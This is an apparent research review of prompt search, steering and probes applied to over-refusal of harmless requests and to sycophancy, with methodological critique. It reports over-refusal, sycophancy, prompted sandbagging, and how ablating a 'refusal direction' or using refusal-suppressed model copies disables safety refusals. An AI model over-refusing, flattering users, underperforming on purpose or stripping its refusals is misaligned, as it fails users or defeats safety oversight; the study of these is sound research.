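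The test used 371 pairs of questions and answers and a small Llama model. The sampled questions were the most fluent of any method's and the closest to real ones. However, they made the answer slightly less probable than the real questions did, and much less probable than plain GCG's prompts did.

Much of the benefit came from the starting question. GCG with the same fluency term produced gibberish when it started from random tokens. When it started from the backwards model's question, its prompts were far more fluent and came close to the sampled ones on both measures. The backwards model, which is not the model under study, may therefore have strongly influenced the final questions. Two versions of the researchers' sampler ended up with similar scores, but both used the same kind of start.

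A language model judge preferred the sampled question in 329 of the 371 cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge was instructed to consider naturalness and foreign characters as well as relevance, and the rival prompts all came from random starts.

In the examples, the sampled questions recover the topic of the original question but not what it asked. The real question for "Roger Federer" asked who had won the most Wimbledon singles titles, while the sampled one was "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". This difference is reasonable, since many questions have Federer as their answer. For "Sebastian Vettel", the sampler returned "what is the most racing drivers worldwide today", which the paper lists with the answer "Lewis Hamilton". A reader would learn that the original question was about motor racing, but not that it asked for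 the youngest champion.

### From latents to behaviours

Cardoso and colleagues give a reason their findings may not apply to behaviours. If a search targets a latent, even a garbled prompt has to act at that place in the model, but a search that targets a behaviour specifies only the result. A model might stop refusing because a prompt changed how it represents the request, or because the prompt drew its attention elsewhere, and the score would be the same. A preference for ordinary text could then help rule out some of the stranger ways a prompt can produce the behaviour.

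Researchers who target behaviours do often need to favour fluent text. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes a search for text that strengthens a safety instruction. Without a constraint, the search returned odd tokens and too much punctuation. The researchers then favoured tokens to which the model assigned high probability and started from a human-written sentence. Much the same combination worked in BayesPrompt.

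A fluent prompt can still work for the wrong reason. Zhou and Ou started with instructions written by a language model and searched for new ones for 24 simple tasks, scoring each on fluency and on success on six examples. Average accuracy on new examples rose from 60.0% to 63.2%, but more than two thirds of that gain came from a single task, and accuracy fell on nine of the 24. In a task about picking out members of a category, the search score improved greatly while accuracy on new examples fell from 81% to 49%. The new instruction added a length requirement that probably fit the six examples by chance.

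In the most telling case, the task was to name the larger of two animals. The original instruction asked for the more intelligent animal, and the model was right 51% of the time. The optimized instruction asked it to "take two numbers and find the one that is more significant", and accuracy rose to 66%. This instruction is readable and passes the check on new inputs, but it describes the wrong task. It also ends with the start of a request for a particular form of answer, which might account for the improvement. Deleting that request, or replacing "numbers" with "animals", would help show which words affected the model's answers.

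## Refusal: what readable prompts, steering and probes each find

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but it also leads them to refuse some harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Researchers call this over-refusal, and it is useful for studying what a model responds to. A model that refuses a harmful request may be responding to the harm or to something that often comes with it, such as an alarming word. Harm can't explain the refusal of a harmless request, so the cause must be something else, perhaps a word, a misunderstanding or a rule the model applies too widely.

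### Searching for harmless requests that models refuse

An, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models*, wrote such requests with a gradient-guided search that builds a text from left to right. It looks for the request q with the highest value of

log P(q | context) + β × log P(refusal | q)

Here "context" is a short introduction such as "A user asks a question to an AI assistant", and "refusal" is the stock phrase the target model usually uses to decline. The first term is higher for requests that are more natural in that setting, and β sets how much the refusal counts. With β = 1, this is BayesPrompt's score.

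An and colleagues noticed that a model often gives its stock refusal a lower probability after a harmless request than after a harmful one, even when it refuses both. In one set of test prompts, that probability alone separated the two kinds of request with a score of 79%, where 50% is chance. A search for the most certain refusal would therefore return harmful requests, so the researchers chose values of β that kept the probability of refusal moderate. They then used GPT-4 to filter out incoherent requests and labelled the rest by hand.

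The search used three open models and produced 3,260 requests. The researchers labelled 2,069 of them harmless and 1,191 controversial, for example because the harm depended on the user's intent. They then tested 20 models. Claude 2.1 refused 70% of the harmless requests, and the newer Claude 3 Opus refused 21%. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters refused 27%, and the 70-billion-parameter version refused 6%.

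Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, used LLM-written prompt search instead. Each round has four steps:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the current request in several ways, adding a seemingly dangerous setting, alarming words or strong emotion. A second call to GPT-4o discards any version that it judges unsafe.
2. The target model, Llama 3.1 8B, replies to each remaining version several times, and the search scores the replies.
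3. GPT-4o combines parts of the best versions into new requests, which go through the same checks.
4. The best request usually replaces the current one. The search sometimes accepts a worse one, which helps it escape dead ends.

The score is the average over the replies of

log P(refusal | reply) + λ × (log-probability of the reply per token)

A separate classifier estimates the first term from the reply. The second term raises the score of replies that the target model gave with confidence. The requests are readable because GPT-4o writes them. This λ is not a fluency penalty, because nothing in the score measures how predictable the request is.

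Wu and colleagues ran the search on 800 instructions and kept 582 requests. Three annotators rated, on average, 93% of these as safe, 5% as debatable and 2% as unsafe. The table shows how often nine models, all from 2024 or earlier, refused these requests and those in two other sets. The second column is for requests that Wu and colleagues made with An and colleagues' method from the same source of instructions, and the third is for XSTest, a set of 250 handwritten prompts.

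| Model | EVOREFUSE | An and colleagues' method | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 65% | 7% | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 | 74% | 28% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 19% | 8% |
| Gemma 7B | 26% | 14% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25% | 11% | 5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 24% | 19% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 24% | 16% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 11% | 0% |

Much of EVOREFUSE's lead comes from the target model. Excluding that model, the averages are 31% for EVOREFUSE and 20% for the other method. But 31% is still far above the 8% for the handwritten prompts, so many of the triggers work on models that the search never used.

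Refusal rates from different studies are hard to compare. Wu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 8% of the requests published by An and colleagues, who reported refusal rates of 27% for the harmless requests and 45% for the controversial ones.

### Alarming words and their context

Wu and colleagues computed the gradient of the refusal with respect to each token to find out which words caused the refusals. Alarming words had the largest gradients. The researchers also rewrote some requests by hand in milder words. Llama refused to give a recipe for a "dangerous" cake that could "explode" with flavour, but answered when the cake was "bold" and could "burst". It refused to explain how to "bomb" a school test but not how to "fail" one. The researchers conclude that models take a shortcut, reacting to alarming words and neglecting the harmless context.

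These examples fit that conclusion, but the search was biased towards it. GPT-4o had instructions to add alarming words, which partly explains why they appear in the final requests. "Manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" had some of the highest gradients, but a search that never inserted such words might have found other causes. The handwritten pairs are few, and the cake example changes two words at once. Another pair changes the request slightly, from "overpower someone with spiciness" to "impress someone with spiciness".

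An and colleagues did not instruct their search to add alarming words, and some of the requests it produced caused refusals without containing any. The researchers attribute some of these refusals to models misreading the user's intention, and others to models applying a safety rule to requests it should not cover. A filter based only on alarming words would miss both kinds of request.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of single words more carefully. They took harmless requests that eight open models had refused and used activations to choose a word in each that seemed to contribute strongly to the refusal. Replacing that word with a synonym that had no association with harm lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed the rate by at most 2 points, so editing alone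 does not explain the drop. This is good evidence that individual words matter, but the models had originally refused these requests, so even a drop of 28 points probably left many refusals in place. Language models, not people, checked that each synonym preserved the meaning.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added one word to the end of each of 20 harmless requests that a Qwen model almost never refused. They used the ten words that most strongly moved the model's activations towards refusal, such as slurs and terms for violent crimes. These words raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points more than neutral words did. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request.

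A model can refuse because of a single word and still be judging the whole request harmful. If someone asks for a soup recipe and the name of a crime follows, the model may interpret the whole message as being about the crime. The word then causes the refusal by changing how the model interprets the request. The reply alone isn't enough to tell whether this happened, because a model can refuse for one reason and then write a different explanation.

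The two studies also looked at where in the model alarming words take effect. Wu and colleagues found that these words influenced other tokens most in the first 15 layers of Llama. Zhang and colleagues found that later layers of Qwen added most of the words' effect on refusal. Both findings can be true if early layers recognize the words and later ones turn them into a tendency to refuse, although the studies used different models and methods.

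### The refusal direction

The best-known steering experiment on refusal used harmful and harmless requests rather than individual words. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a direction r by difference of means, subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones. They read the activations at the tokens that a chat program adds after the user's text to mark the start of the model's reply. Each combination of layer and token gives a different candidate for r. They chose among the candidates by adding or removing each one and measuring how refusals changed.

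In all 13 chat models tested, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters, adding the chosen direction made the model refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga, and removing it made refusals of harmful requests much rarer. This is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal. But the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, since the harmful and harmless requests differ in both.

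Zhang and colleagues found a related direction by varying the words and the requests separately. They added each of 24 alarming words to each of 96 requests, then repeated this with a neutral word of the same length in place of each alarming one, such as "garden" for "bomb". For request p and word pair w, they split the resulting difference in activation into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

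Here μ is the average over all requests and words, A depends only on the request, B depends only on the word, and I is the remainder. Just before the reply, μ accounted for 30% of the squared length of the differences and B for 15%, so different alarming words push the model largely the same way. At the position of the word itself, 70% to 88% of the difference was specific to the word, and it barely predicted refusal. The model seems to represent the specific word first and only later convert this into a more general signal.

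This experiment also avoids the problem of overlong steering vectors, because Zhang and colleagues measured steering strength in multiples of μ, the average shift that an alarming word causes. Adding half of μ, a change of realistic size, raised the refusal rate on 256 harmless requests by only about 6 percentage points.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, tested whether a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters relies on the refusal direction when nobody is steering it. Using 64 harmful requests, they first disrupted the connections between components that contributed most to the activation's position along that direction. The average log-odds of a refusal fell from 4.9 (about 140 to 1 in favour) to −9.7 (about 17,000 to 1 against). At one middle layer, they then restored only the activation's original position along the refusal direction, a single number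 for each token of the prompt. The log-odds rose to 4.1 (about 60 to 1 in favour), recovering 94% of the loss.

The researchers chose these connections because they feed the refusal direction, so some recovery was likely. But the same connections carry other information, and if refusal had depended heavily on that information, restoring one number per token would not have been enough. The researchers note that the result does not show that every natural refusal depends on a single direction.

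### Harmfulness and refusal

If the refusal direction represented harm, models would refuse harmless requests because they represented them as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared harmless requests that models refused and harmful requests that models answered with ordinary cases, at two positions in the prompt.

At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, and harmless requests that the model went on to refuse tended to lie closer to other harmless requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and the same requests lay closer to other refused requests. The model seems to represent these requests as harmless and refuse them anyway. *HARC*, a 2026 paper on safety training, also describes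 harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone cannot show what each direction means. Zhao and colleagues added a question after each harmless request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No". The researchers take this as evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm and the refusal direction does not.

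The evidence for the harmfulness direction is fairly strong, because "Certainly" is an unusual way to refuse. The evidence for the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a common word in refusals. The direction may have pushed the model towards "No" regardless of how harmful it judged the request to be. When a reader raised a similar concern, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction mainly elicits refusal words, and that without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly" the model would sometimes decline to answer at all. Swapping the labels so that "No" meant the request could cause harm would help, because a direction that merely favoured "No" would then appear to change the judgement.

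In the experiment where Qwen treated an added word as part of the request, the replies suggest that the word changed the model's understanding of the request. In the other study, the groupings suggest that the model still represents many refused harmless requests as harmless. The two studies used different requests and models, and slurs and crimes may change the apparent meaning of a request more than a word like "explode" does. Reading the harmfulness direction before and after adding such a word would show whether both can be true of the same request.

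### Several directions with much the same effect

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to safety, such as missing information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and harmless requests that sound dangerous. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, so the directions overlap but are clearly different.

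Yet steering along any of the 11 directions produced a similar trade-off. As the strength increased, the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Geometry may explain part of this. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, moving an activation 10 units along one also moves it 5 units along the other. A strong push in any of the directions therefore also moves the activation along whatever they have in common.

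Removing a direction showed a larger difference between kinds of refusal. Without the direction computed from safety refusals, the model almost stopped refusing harmless requests (over-refusal), but it still declined 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. Over-refusal therefore seems to depend on the same direction as safety refusals, while the other kinds depend partly on something else.

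Joad and colleagues also examined SAE latents and found a core set that many kinds of refusal shared, and more specialized latents that affected how the model refused. Steering produced replies that cited a policy, asked for missing details or gently changed the subject, depending on the direction.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, isolated this effect on wording. They computed one direction from harmful requests and another from questions about the model itself, such as its hidden instructions, comparing each set with ordinary questions. A related pair of directions, fitted with a linear classifier, lay about 75 degrees apart. They then added the harmful-request direction while Gemma 2 9B responded to ten questions about itself that it already refused to answer. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its use of words such as "harmful"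 and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the rate was between 1.1 and 2.2. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect.

In a separate test, the researchers made Gemma behave as though latents associated with harmful requests were active, and it refused 8 of 50 ordinary questions. It refused to explain how to learn Spanish, calling this "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". Nothing in the question was dangerous, so that explanation came from the intervention. The samples are small and cover one family of models, but they show why a model's stated reason for refusing is poor evidence of how it assessed the request.

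This also matters for prompt searches, because many of them reward particular refusal wording. An and colleagues suggest using a more specific refusal, such as one that mentions copyright, to find requests that trigger a particular rule. Such a search may find what makes the model talk about copyright, which may not be what makes it refuse.

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, looked for individual SAE latents that affect refusal in two models. Some had labels related to harm or violence, but most had labels related to punctuation or code. The researchers suggest that these latents may represent general grammatical structure, or that the texts used to label them were unsuitable. Text optimized for one of these latents could therefore be full of brackets or commas, and not look like an explanation, but still point to something that affects refusal.

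The study also found backup latents. About two thirds of the latents the search identified were inactive at first, and some became active only after the researchers suppressed others. So if the model still refuses after a latent is removed, that is weak evidence that it does not normally use that latent.

### What a refusal probe reads

What a probe learns depends on its training examples. Most refused requests are harmful and most accepted ones are harmless, so a probe trained to detect refusal can succeed by detecting harm, and a probe trained to detect harm can succeed by detecting refusal. Harmless requests that the model refuses separate the two. A probe for harm should treat them like other harmless requests, while a probe for refusal should treat them like refused harmful ones.

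What a probe detects also depends on its token position. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a probe on the last token of the request mostly detects harmfulness, while one on the last token of the whole prompt mostly detects whether the model will refuse, a difference that the label "safety probe" would hide.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) shows that a probe for harm can be accurate without revealing what the model does. The study covered 12 small models from four families, each with a base model, a chat model and a copy of the chat model that others had altered to suppress refusal. A direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts per model scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time.

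The probe's accuracy on the altered copies was within 0.3 percentage points of its accuracy on the chat models. The altered copies still contained information about harm, although the refusals that normally follow from it had been suppressed. Probe accuracy alone therefore could not show which model would refuse.

High accuracy also doesn't identify a single direction. In the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer compared two directions from the same layer, one computed from activations pooled across the prompt and the other from activations at the last token. The directions were 73 degrees apart on average, but each separated harmful from harmless requests well, even when tested on activations gathered the other way. The angle is consistent with the claim that different positions hold different concepts, but pooling could also produce it by changing the shape of the data.

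Small details of the training set can also distort a probe's results. In Llorente-Saguer's study, the harmful prompts all ended in a full stop, while the harmless ones usually did not. Checking only the final character could have separated them almost perfectly, so Llorente-Saguer removed the closing punctuation before fitting anything. Small samples can also make a probe unreliable. Khindkar and Povarova fitted their classifiers to ten prompts per group, using activations of 3,584 numbers. With so many numbers and so few examples, some direction will always separate the groups perfectly, so they relied on interventions for their evidence.

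### One request and three tools

Suppose a model refuses the earlier question "How do I kill a Python process that has frozen?" nine times out of ten. Either the word "kill" triggers the refusal, or the model classifies the request as harmful, perhaps because it interprets "Python" as the snake.

A researcher first runs a prompt search, starting from this question. The search returns "My program has frozen and I'm desperate to kill it", which the model refuses every time. The model stops refusing when the researcher deletes "desperate to kill it", but still refuses every time when the researcher changes "desperate" to "trying". The search has drawn attention to "kill", but the result fits both explanations.

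Next she tries steering. On a scale where accepted requests average 1 along the refusal direction and refused requests average 9, the Python question scores 8. Moving it to 1 makes the model answer, so this refusal depends on the same direction as the model's other refusals. The result doesn't show what moved the question to 8. She then lowers the activation along the harmfulness direction, and the model still refuses nine times out of ten. This is evidence against the explanation that the model refuses because it judges the question harmful, though a backup mechanism in the model could have preserved that judgement.

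Finally, she applies two probes. The probe on the last token of the request gives a 5% probability that the request is harmful, and the probe on the last token of the whole prompt gives a 95% probability that the model will refuse.

The search and the first probe seem to disagree. The optimized sentence suggests that the model is reacting to violence, while the probe indicates that the model represents the request as harmless. The word may cause a refusal without the model representing the request as harmful. But the probe may have learned only blatant kinds of harm, or the model may represent the harm only after the position that the probe reads. Using the probe's direction as a search target, as ContextBench did for a planted trigger, would not help if the probe had learned the wrong concept.

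Editing the request is a more direct test:

| Request | If the model reacts to "kill" | If the model judges the request harmful |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I terminate a Python process that has frozen?" | It answers | It answers if "kill" caused the misjudgement, and otherwise refuses |
| "Which Linux command will kill a frozen Python program on my own laptop?" | It refuses | It answers |

The first edit removes "kill", much like the synonym swaps in the experiments on alarming words. It shows whether the word matters but not how, because removing it also removes the most likely source of a misunderstanding. The second edit distinguishes between the explanations because it keeps "kill" and makes the harmless meaning hard to miss. The model is probably reacting to the word if it still refuses eight times out of ten, and had probably misjudged the request if it refuses only once.

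The second version is also worded differently, so she needs a control that changes the wording without clarifying the meaning, such as "I was wondering over breakfast how to kill a Python process that has frozen." If refusals also fall sharply with this control, the extra words may have weakened the effect of "kill". Replacing "Python" with "Java", another programming language, would test the idea about the snake. She would need to repeat these edits on many harmless requests, with words such as "shoot", "attack" and "explode", before concluding anything about how the model handles alarming words in general.

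## Prompts that reduce flattery: three kinds of search against direct steering

A language model is sycophantic if it agrees with a user's stated opinion whether or not the opinion is right. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu searched for short prompts that move a model's activations away from a direction for sycophancy. They compared these prompts with prompts found by GCG, prompts written by another language model, and direct steering on the same tests.

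The researchers call tendencies such as sycophancy personas. They also studied hallucination, which they measured as choosing false answers to factual questions, and short-term reward, a preference for quick gains over better long-term outcomes.

### Two ways to build the direction

Both of their methods start with a set of examples that show the persona and a set that do not. RESGA (Residual Gradient Ascent) uses the difference-of-means direction. SAEGA (Sparse Autoencoder Gradient Ascent) finds the 20 SAE latents whose average activation differs most between the sets, and combines them:

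v = sum over the 20 latents of w × (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here w is the direction that the autoencoder uses to detect a latent, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the latent's average activations with and without the persona. A latent that averages 6 on sycophantic examples and 2 on the others contributes 4w, while one with averages of 1 and 3 contributes −2w.

Each method then searches for the prompt t with the highest value of

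f(t) = −(e(t) · v) / ‖e(t)‖

where e(t) is the activation at the last token and ‖e(t)‖ is its length. Dividing by the length stops the search from raising the score just by making the activation longer. If v is (2, 0), an activation of (3, 4) scores −1.2, (0, 5) scores 0 and (−3, 4) scores 1.2. The maximum is 2, for any activation that points directly away from v. The objective therefore rewards the opposite of sycophancy more than neutrality. It also constrains only the angle between the activation and v, whereas a search could instead try to match a full steered activation.

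The search algorithm, EPO, runs for 1,000 rounds with 100 prompts of eight tokens each. It appends each prompt to a changing batch of training questions, so the same eight tokens have to work for many questions.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The error rate is the percentage of questions on which a model assigns a higher probability to the unwanted answer than to the alternative.

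### How ProTeGi writes prompts

Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, introduced ProTeGi, a form of LLM-written prompt search. Its "gradients" are written criticisms of a prompt, not calculations. In their experiments, each round had four steps:

1. Run the current prompt on 64 examples and collect the model's mistakes.
2. Show a language model the prompt and four of the mistakes, and ask for four criticisms of the prompt that could explain them. Repeat this with other groups of mistakes.
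3. Ask the language model to edit the prompt in response to each criticism, then to write two paraphrases of each edited version.
4. Test a random selection of the new prompts and keep the best four for the next round.

Testing every prompt on all the data would be expensive, so ProTeGi decides as it goes which prompts deserve more tests. One of the rules that Pryzant and colleagues tried picks the prompt with the highest value of

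Q + c × √(ln t / N)

where Q is the prompt's average score so far, N is the number of tests it has had, t is the total number of tests, and c sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose c is 1, one prompt has averaged 0.70 over 50 tests, and another has averaged 0.65 over five. Their values are 0.98 and 1.55, so the rule next tests the prompt with the lower average, because five tests say little about how good it is.

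On four classification tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, ProTeGi's prompts scored 15.3% higher on average than the starting prompts, but only 3.9% higher than those from a search that rewrote prompts without any criticism. Most of the gain therefore came from producing and testing many versions, and less came from the criticisms.

### The results

In the persona study, GPT-4o wrote the prompts for ProTeGi. The table shows average error rates over the three models, where lower is better.

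| Method | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Short-term reward | All nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 80.2 | 51.5 | 55.7 | 62.43 |
| Direct steering | 71.2 | 48.3 | 48.8 | 56.10 |
| Handwritten prompt | 74.2 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 55.45 |
| GCG | 62.7 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 53.60 |
| ProTeGi | 60.8 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 47.44 |
| SAEGA | 56.8 | 45.6 | 36.8 | 46.44 |
| RESGA | 54.4 | 45.9 | 37.2 | 45.83 |

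ProTeGi came within 1.6 points of RESGA and one point of SAEGA without using the models' activations. Their lead comes from sycophancy, and ProTeGi did slightly better than both on the other two tasks combined. But its average depends heavily on two very good results, 21.0% for Qwen on short-term reward and 38.4% for Gemma on hallucination. RESGA and SAEGA each beat it on the other seven tests. The published scores have no error margins, so a gap of one or two points is too small to rank the methods.

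Direct steering did slightly worse on average than handwritten instructions such as "Answer honestly". The best method also varied between models. On Gemma, GCG reduced sycophancy to 58.7%, compared with 62.7% for RESGA and 70.7% for SAEGA.

The paper's summary reports that sycophancy fell from 79.24% to 49.90%. These figures are SAEGA's averages for Llama and Qwen only. With Gemma included, the average fell from 80.2% to 56.8%.

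The researchers also chose their prompts by performance on validation examples, and they report results on validation examples. If these were the same examples, the scores are probably a little better than they would be on new ones.

### What the direction contributes

To check that the direction mattered, the researchers repeated the search with a random direction. The resulting prompts left sycophancy at 80.1%, almost exactly the rate without a prompt. Their average over all nine tests was 67.5%, worse than no intervention. So adding eight optimized tokens does not reduce sycophancy unless the target direction contains relevant information.

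The random-direction control does not show what information the computed direction contains. If the sycophantic answer was usually (A) in the examples used to compute that direction, it would partly represent the difference between the letters A and B. A random direction would contain little about either the letters or sycophancy, so it would fail whichever of the two made the computed direction work.

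In another test, the researchers kept the persona direction but replaced the gradient shortlist with random token swaps. The average error rate was 57.7%, about 12 points higher than RESGA's, so the gradient helped. A third test used the models' answers as the target instead of the direction. Its nine scores are identical to those listed for GCG, so it adds no separate evidence.

The researchers also counted the SAE latents active on each token. The count was normally about 50, but direct steering raised it above 150. RESGA's prompts raised it less, and SAEGA's kept it between 50 and 60. This supports the concern that strong steering pushes activations outside their usual range. A steering vector, unlike a prompt, can produce activations that the model would not compute from any text.

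A normal number of active latents does not mean that they are the normal ones for the question, since a recipe and a line of code might each activate about 50. Saini and colleagues also report that SAEGA suppresses "causally relevant" sycophancy latents. However, they selected latents whose activations differed between the two sets of examples, which is a correlation, and then built the search target from them. The suppression of such latents is therefore unsurprising, and it does not show that the model relies on them when it flatters a user.

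### What the prompts look like

When the search started from random tokens, it mostly produced incoherent mixtures of languages, code and symbols. One exception, which RESGA produced to reduce sycophancy in Llama, was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,". This prompt is ordinary English but has no apparent connection to sycophancy.

The researchers also started some searches from a readable instruction. The table shows three of these, apparently from the sycophancy test, with error rates in brackets.

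| Starting instruction | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|
| "Let's think critically and disagree if necessary." (69.2%) | "think twice and ask if necessary. Yet" (56.3%) |
| "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully." (71.2%) | "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions" (51.7%) |
| "Let us evaluate this claim purely based on objective evidence." (72.1%) | "Let's examine the process step by step." (59.4%) |

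These prompts are much easier to read, and they suggest that the model flatters less when told to be careful or to correct mistakes. But the starting instructions express the same ideas, often more clearly, and worked much less well. In the second row, both versions ask the model to correct misconceptions, yet their error rates differ by more than 19 points. This is close to a failed paraphrase check. The difference may come from "respectfully", which the search removed, or from the stray "question." at the beginning. Restoring the first and deleting the second, in separate tests, would show which one matters.

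In the first row, the search even removed "disagree", the word most directly opposed to flattery, and added "Yet" at the end, where an objection would naturally follow. Deleting "Yet" or replacing it with "But" could test whether the word reduces flattery by prompting an objection.

The best evidence that some prompts act through meaning is which words they made more or less likely in the model's output. SAEGA's prompts for sycophancy made "Yes", "True" and "Agree" less likely and "However" and "But" more likely. For short-term reward, prompts from both methods made "Future", "Long" and "Wait" more likely. These words fit the personas and are not answer letters. A comparison with prompts optimized for random directions would show whether garbled text tends to make "However" more likely regardless of the direction.

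### Answer letters

The sycophancy test asks the model to choose between two lettered answers, and the sycophantic one is often (A). Saini and colleagues found that some prompts, particularly RESGA's, inserted the other letter. One ended in "al al b". The researchers call this token priming, because a token that has already appeared becomes more likely to appear again, and they attribute it to induction heads, components that continue patterns from earlier in the text. Such a prompt can, as they acknowledge, offset the imbalance in the letters without changing how the model reasons, in which case it provides no evidence about sycophancy.

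SAEGA may use the same shortcut. Its lowest error rate on any test was 31.5%, for Llama on short-term reward, and the example prompt published for that test contains a capital B.

Naming an answer can have a large effect in ordinary conversation too. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) compared objections such as "I think you are wrong" with versions that also named an answer. Naming one raised the share of replies that matched it by 14 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of question. A user's claim that an answer is correct is a stronger cue than a stray letter, so the effect of priming alone could be smaller.

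Using each letter equally often for the sycophantic answer does not solve the problem. Suppose a model agrees with the user on 80 of 100 questions, and a prompt then turns half of its A answers into B:

| | Agrees when the sycophantic answer is A | Agrees when it is B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| With the prompt | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 65% |

Sycophancy seems to fall by 15 points in the total, but the prompt affected only which letter the model chose. This is visible only when the results for A and B are separated.

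Researchers had noticed the connection between letters and sycophancy years earlier. A 2023 post on tests from the same collection, *understanding and visualizing sycophancy datasets*, reports that steering with a sycophancy vector made models more likely to pick A over B on neutral questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) balanced the letters before computing their vectors, but still found that a vector often worked better when the wanted answer had a particular letter. The favoured letter varied between tests. Steering was unreliable on some tests, including the short-term reward test.

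For one measurement, the persona study's researchers subtracted the model's score for answer B from its score for answer A at each layer, and described the growing difference as a growing sycophantic bias. This is correct only for questions on which A is the sycophantic answer. With SAEGA's prompts, the difference stayed near zero throughout, which could mean that the model had stopped favouring the user's opinion or that it no longer preferred either answer.

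### Does 50% mean neutral?

Saini and colleagues call a 50% error rate on sycophancy "perfect neutralization", because the model agrees with the user as often as it disagrees. But a model could also score 50% on a two-choice test by guessing, or by always answering B if A and B are correct equally often. They also describe SAEGA's effect as "statistically indistinguishable from random choice".

The activations are ambiguous in the same way. With SAEGA's prompts, they clustered tightly around zero along the sycophancy direction, which the researchers interpret as neutrality on each question. But every question ended with the same eight tokens, which could also explain the clustering if they dominated the activations and left little information about the question itself.

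Some of the error rates are too far below 50% to come from random answers. On short-term reward, RESGA and SAEGA reduced the error rate to between 31.5% and 40.5%. This makes it more likely that the prompts have a systematic effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is related to patience or flattery. A preference for B could produce the same scores if the unwanted answer was usually A.

In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered two larger models away from sycophancy. They treated a drop in the sycophancy rate to about 50% as a possible sign of damage, and flagged a model as degraded if its preference for the sycophantic answer also approached the level seen with random vectors. On one model, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, so part of the intended vectors' effect may have come from disturbing the model.

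Three controls would help to separate a model that ignores the user's opinion from one that guesses or always picks B:

| Control | A model that ignores the opinion | A model that guesses | A model that always picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the answers' letters | Chooses the same statement | Chooses the same statement about half the time | Chooses the other statement |
| Reverse the user's opinion | Chooses the same statement | Chooses the same statement about half the time | Chooses the same statement |
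| Ask factual questions without an opinion | Is about as accurate as before | Is right about half the time | Is right about half the time if the letters are balanced |

The paper reports none of these controls. Its closest check for damage is a test of how well the models predict ordinary text after one of the prompts. Perplexity fell slightly in Llama and Gemma and rose from 10.9 to 12.5 in Qwen. So the models could still process text, but the test does not show whether they could still choose the better of two answers.

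In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) found that Llama 3 8B, when told to answer ten-choice questions wrongly, mostly chose by letter rather than avoiding answers it knew to be right. Its accuracy fell, but it chose E about half the time, even after Cacioli moved every answer to a different letter. When the correct answer was E, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 38% when it was trying to answer correctly. Kelkar and colleagues asked every question in both orders for a similar reason, since one of their models had a 93% bias towards A.

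A model's accuracy when the user gives no opinion is a baseline for measuring what an opinion changes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts only questions that a model answers correctly without a user opinion, both in the original option order and with the options swapped. It then measures how often a wrong opinion from the user changes the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in the persona study, this happened on 32.8% of those questions. A model that guessed would fail many of the initial checks instead of appearing neutral.

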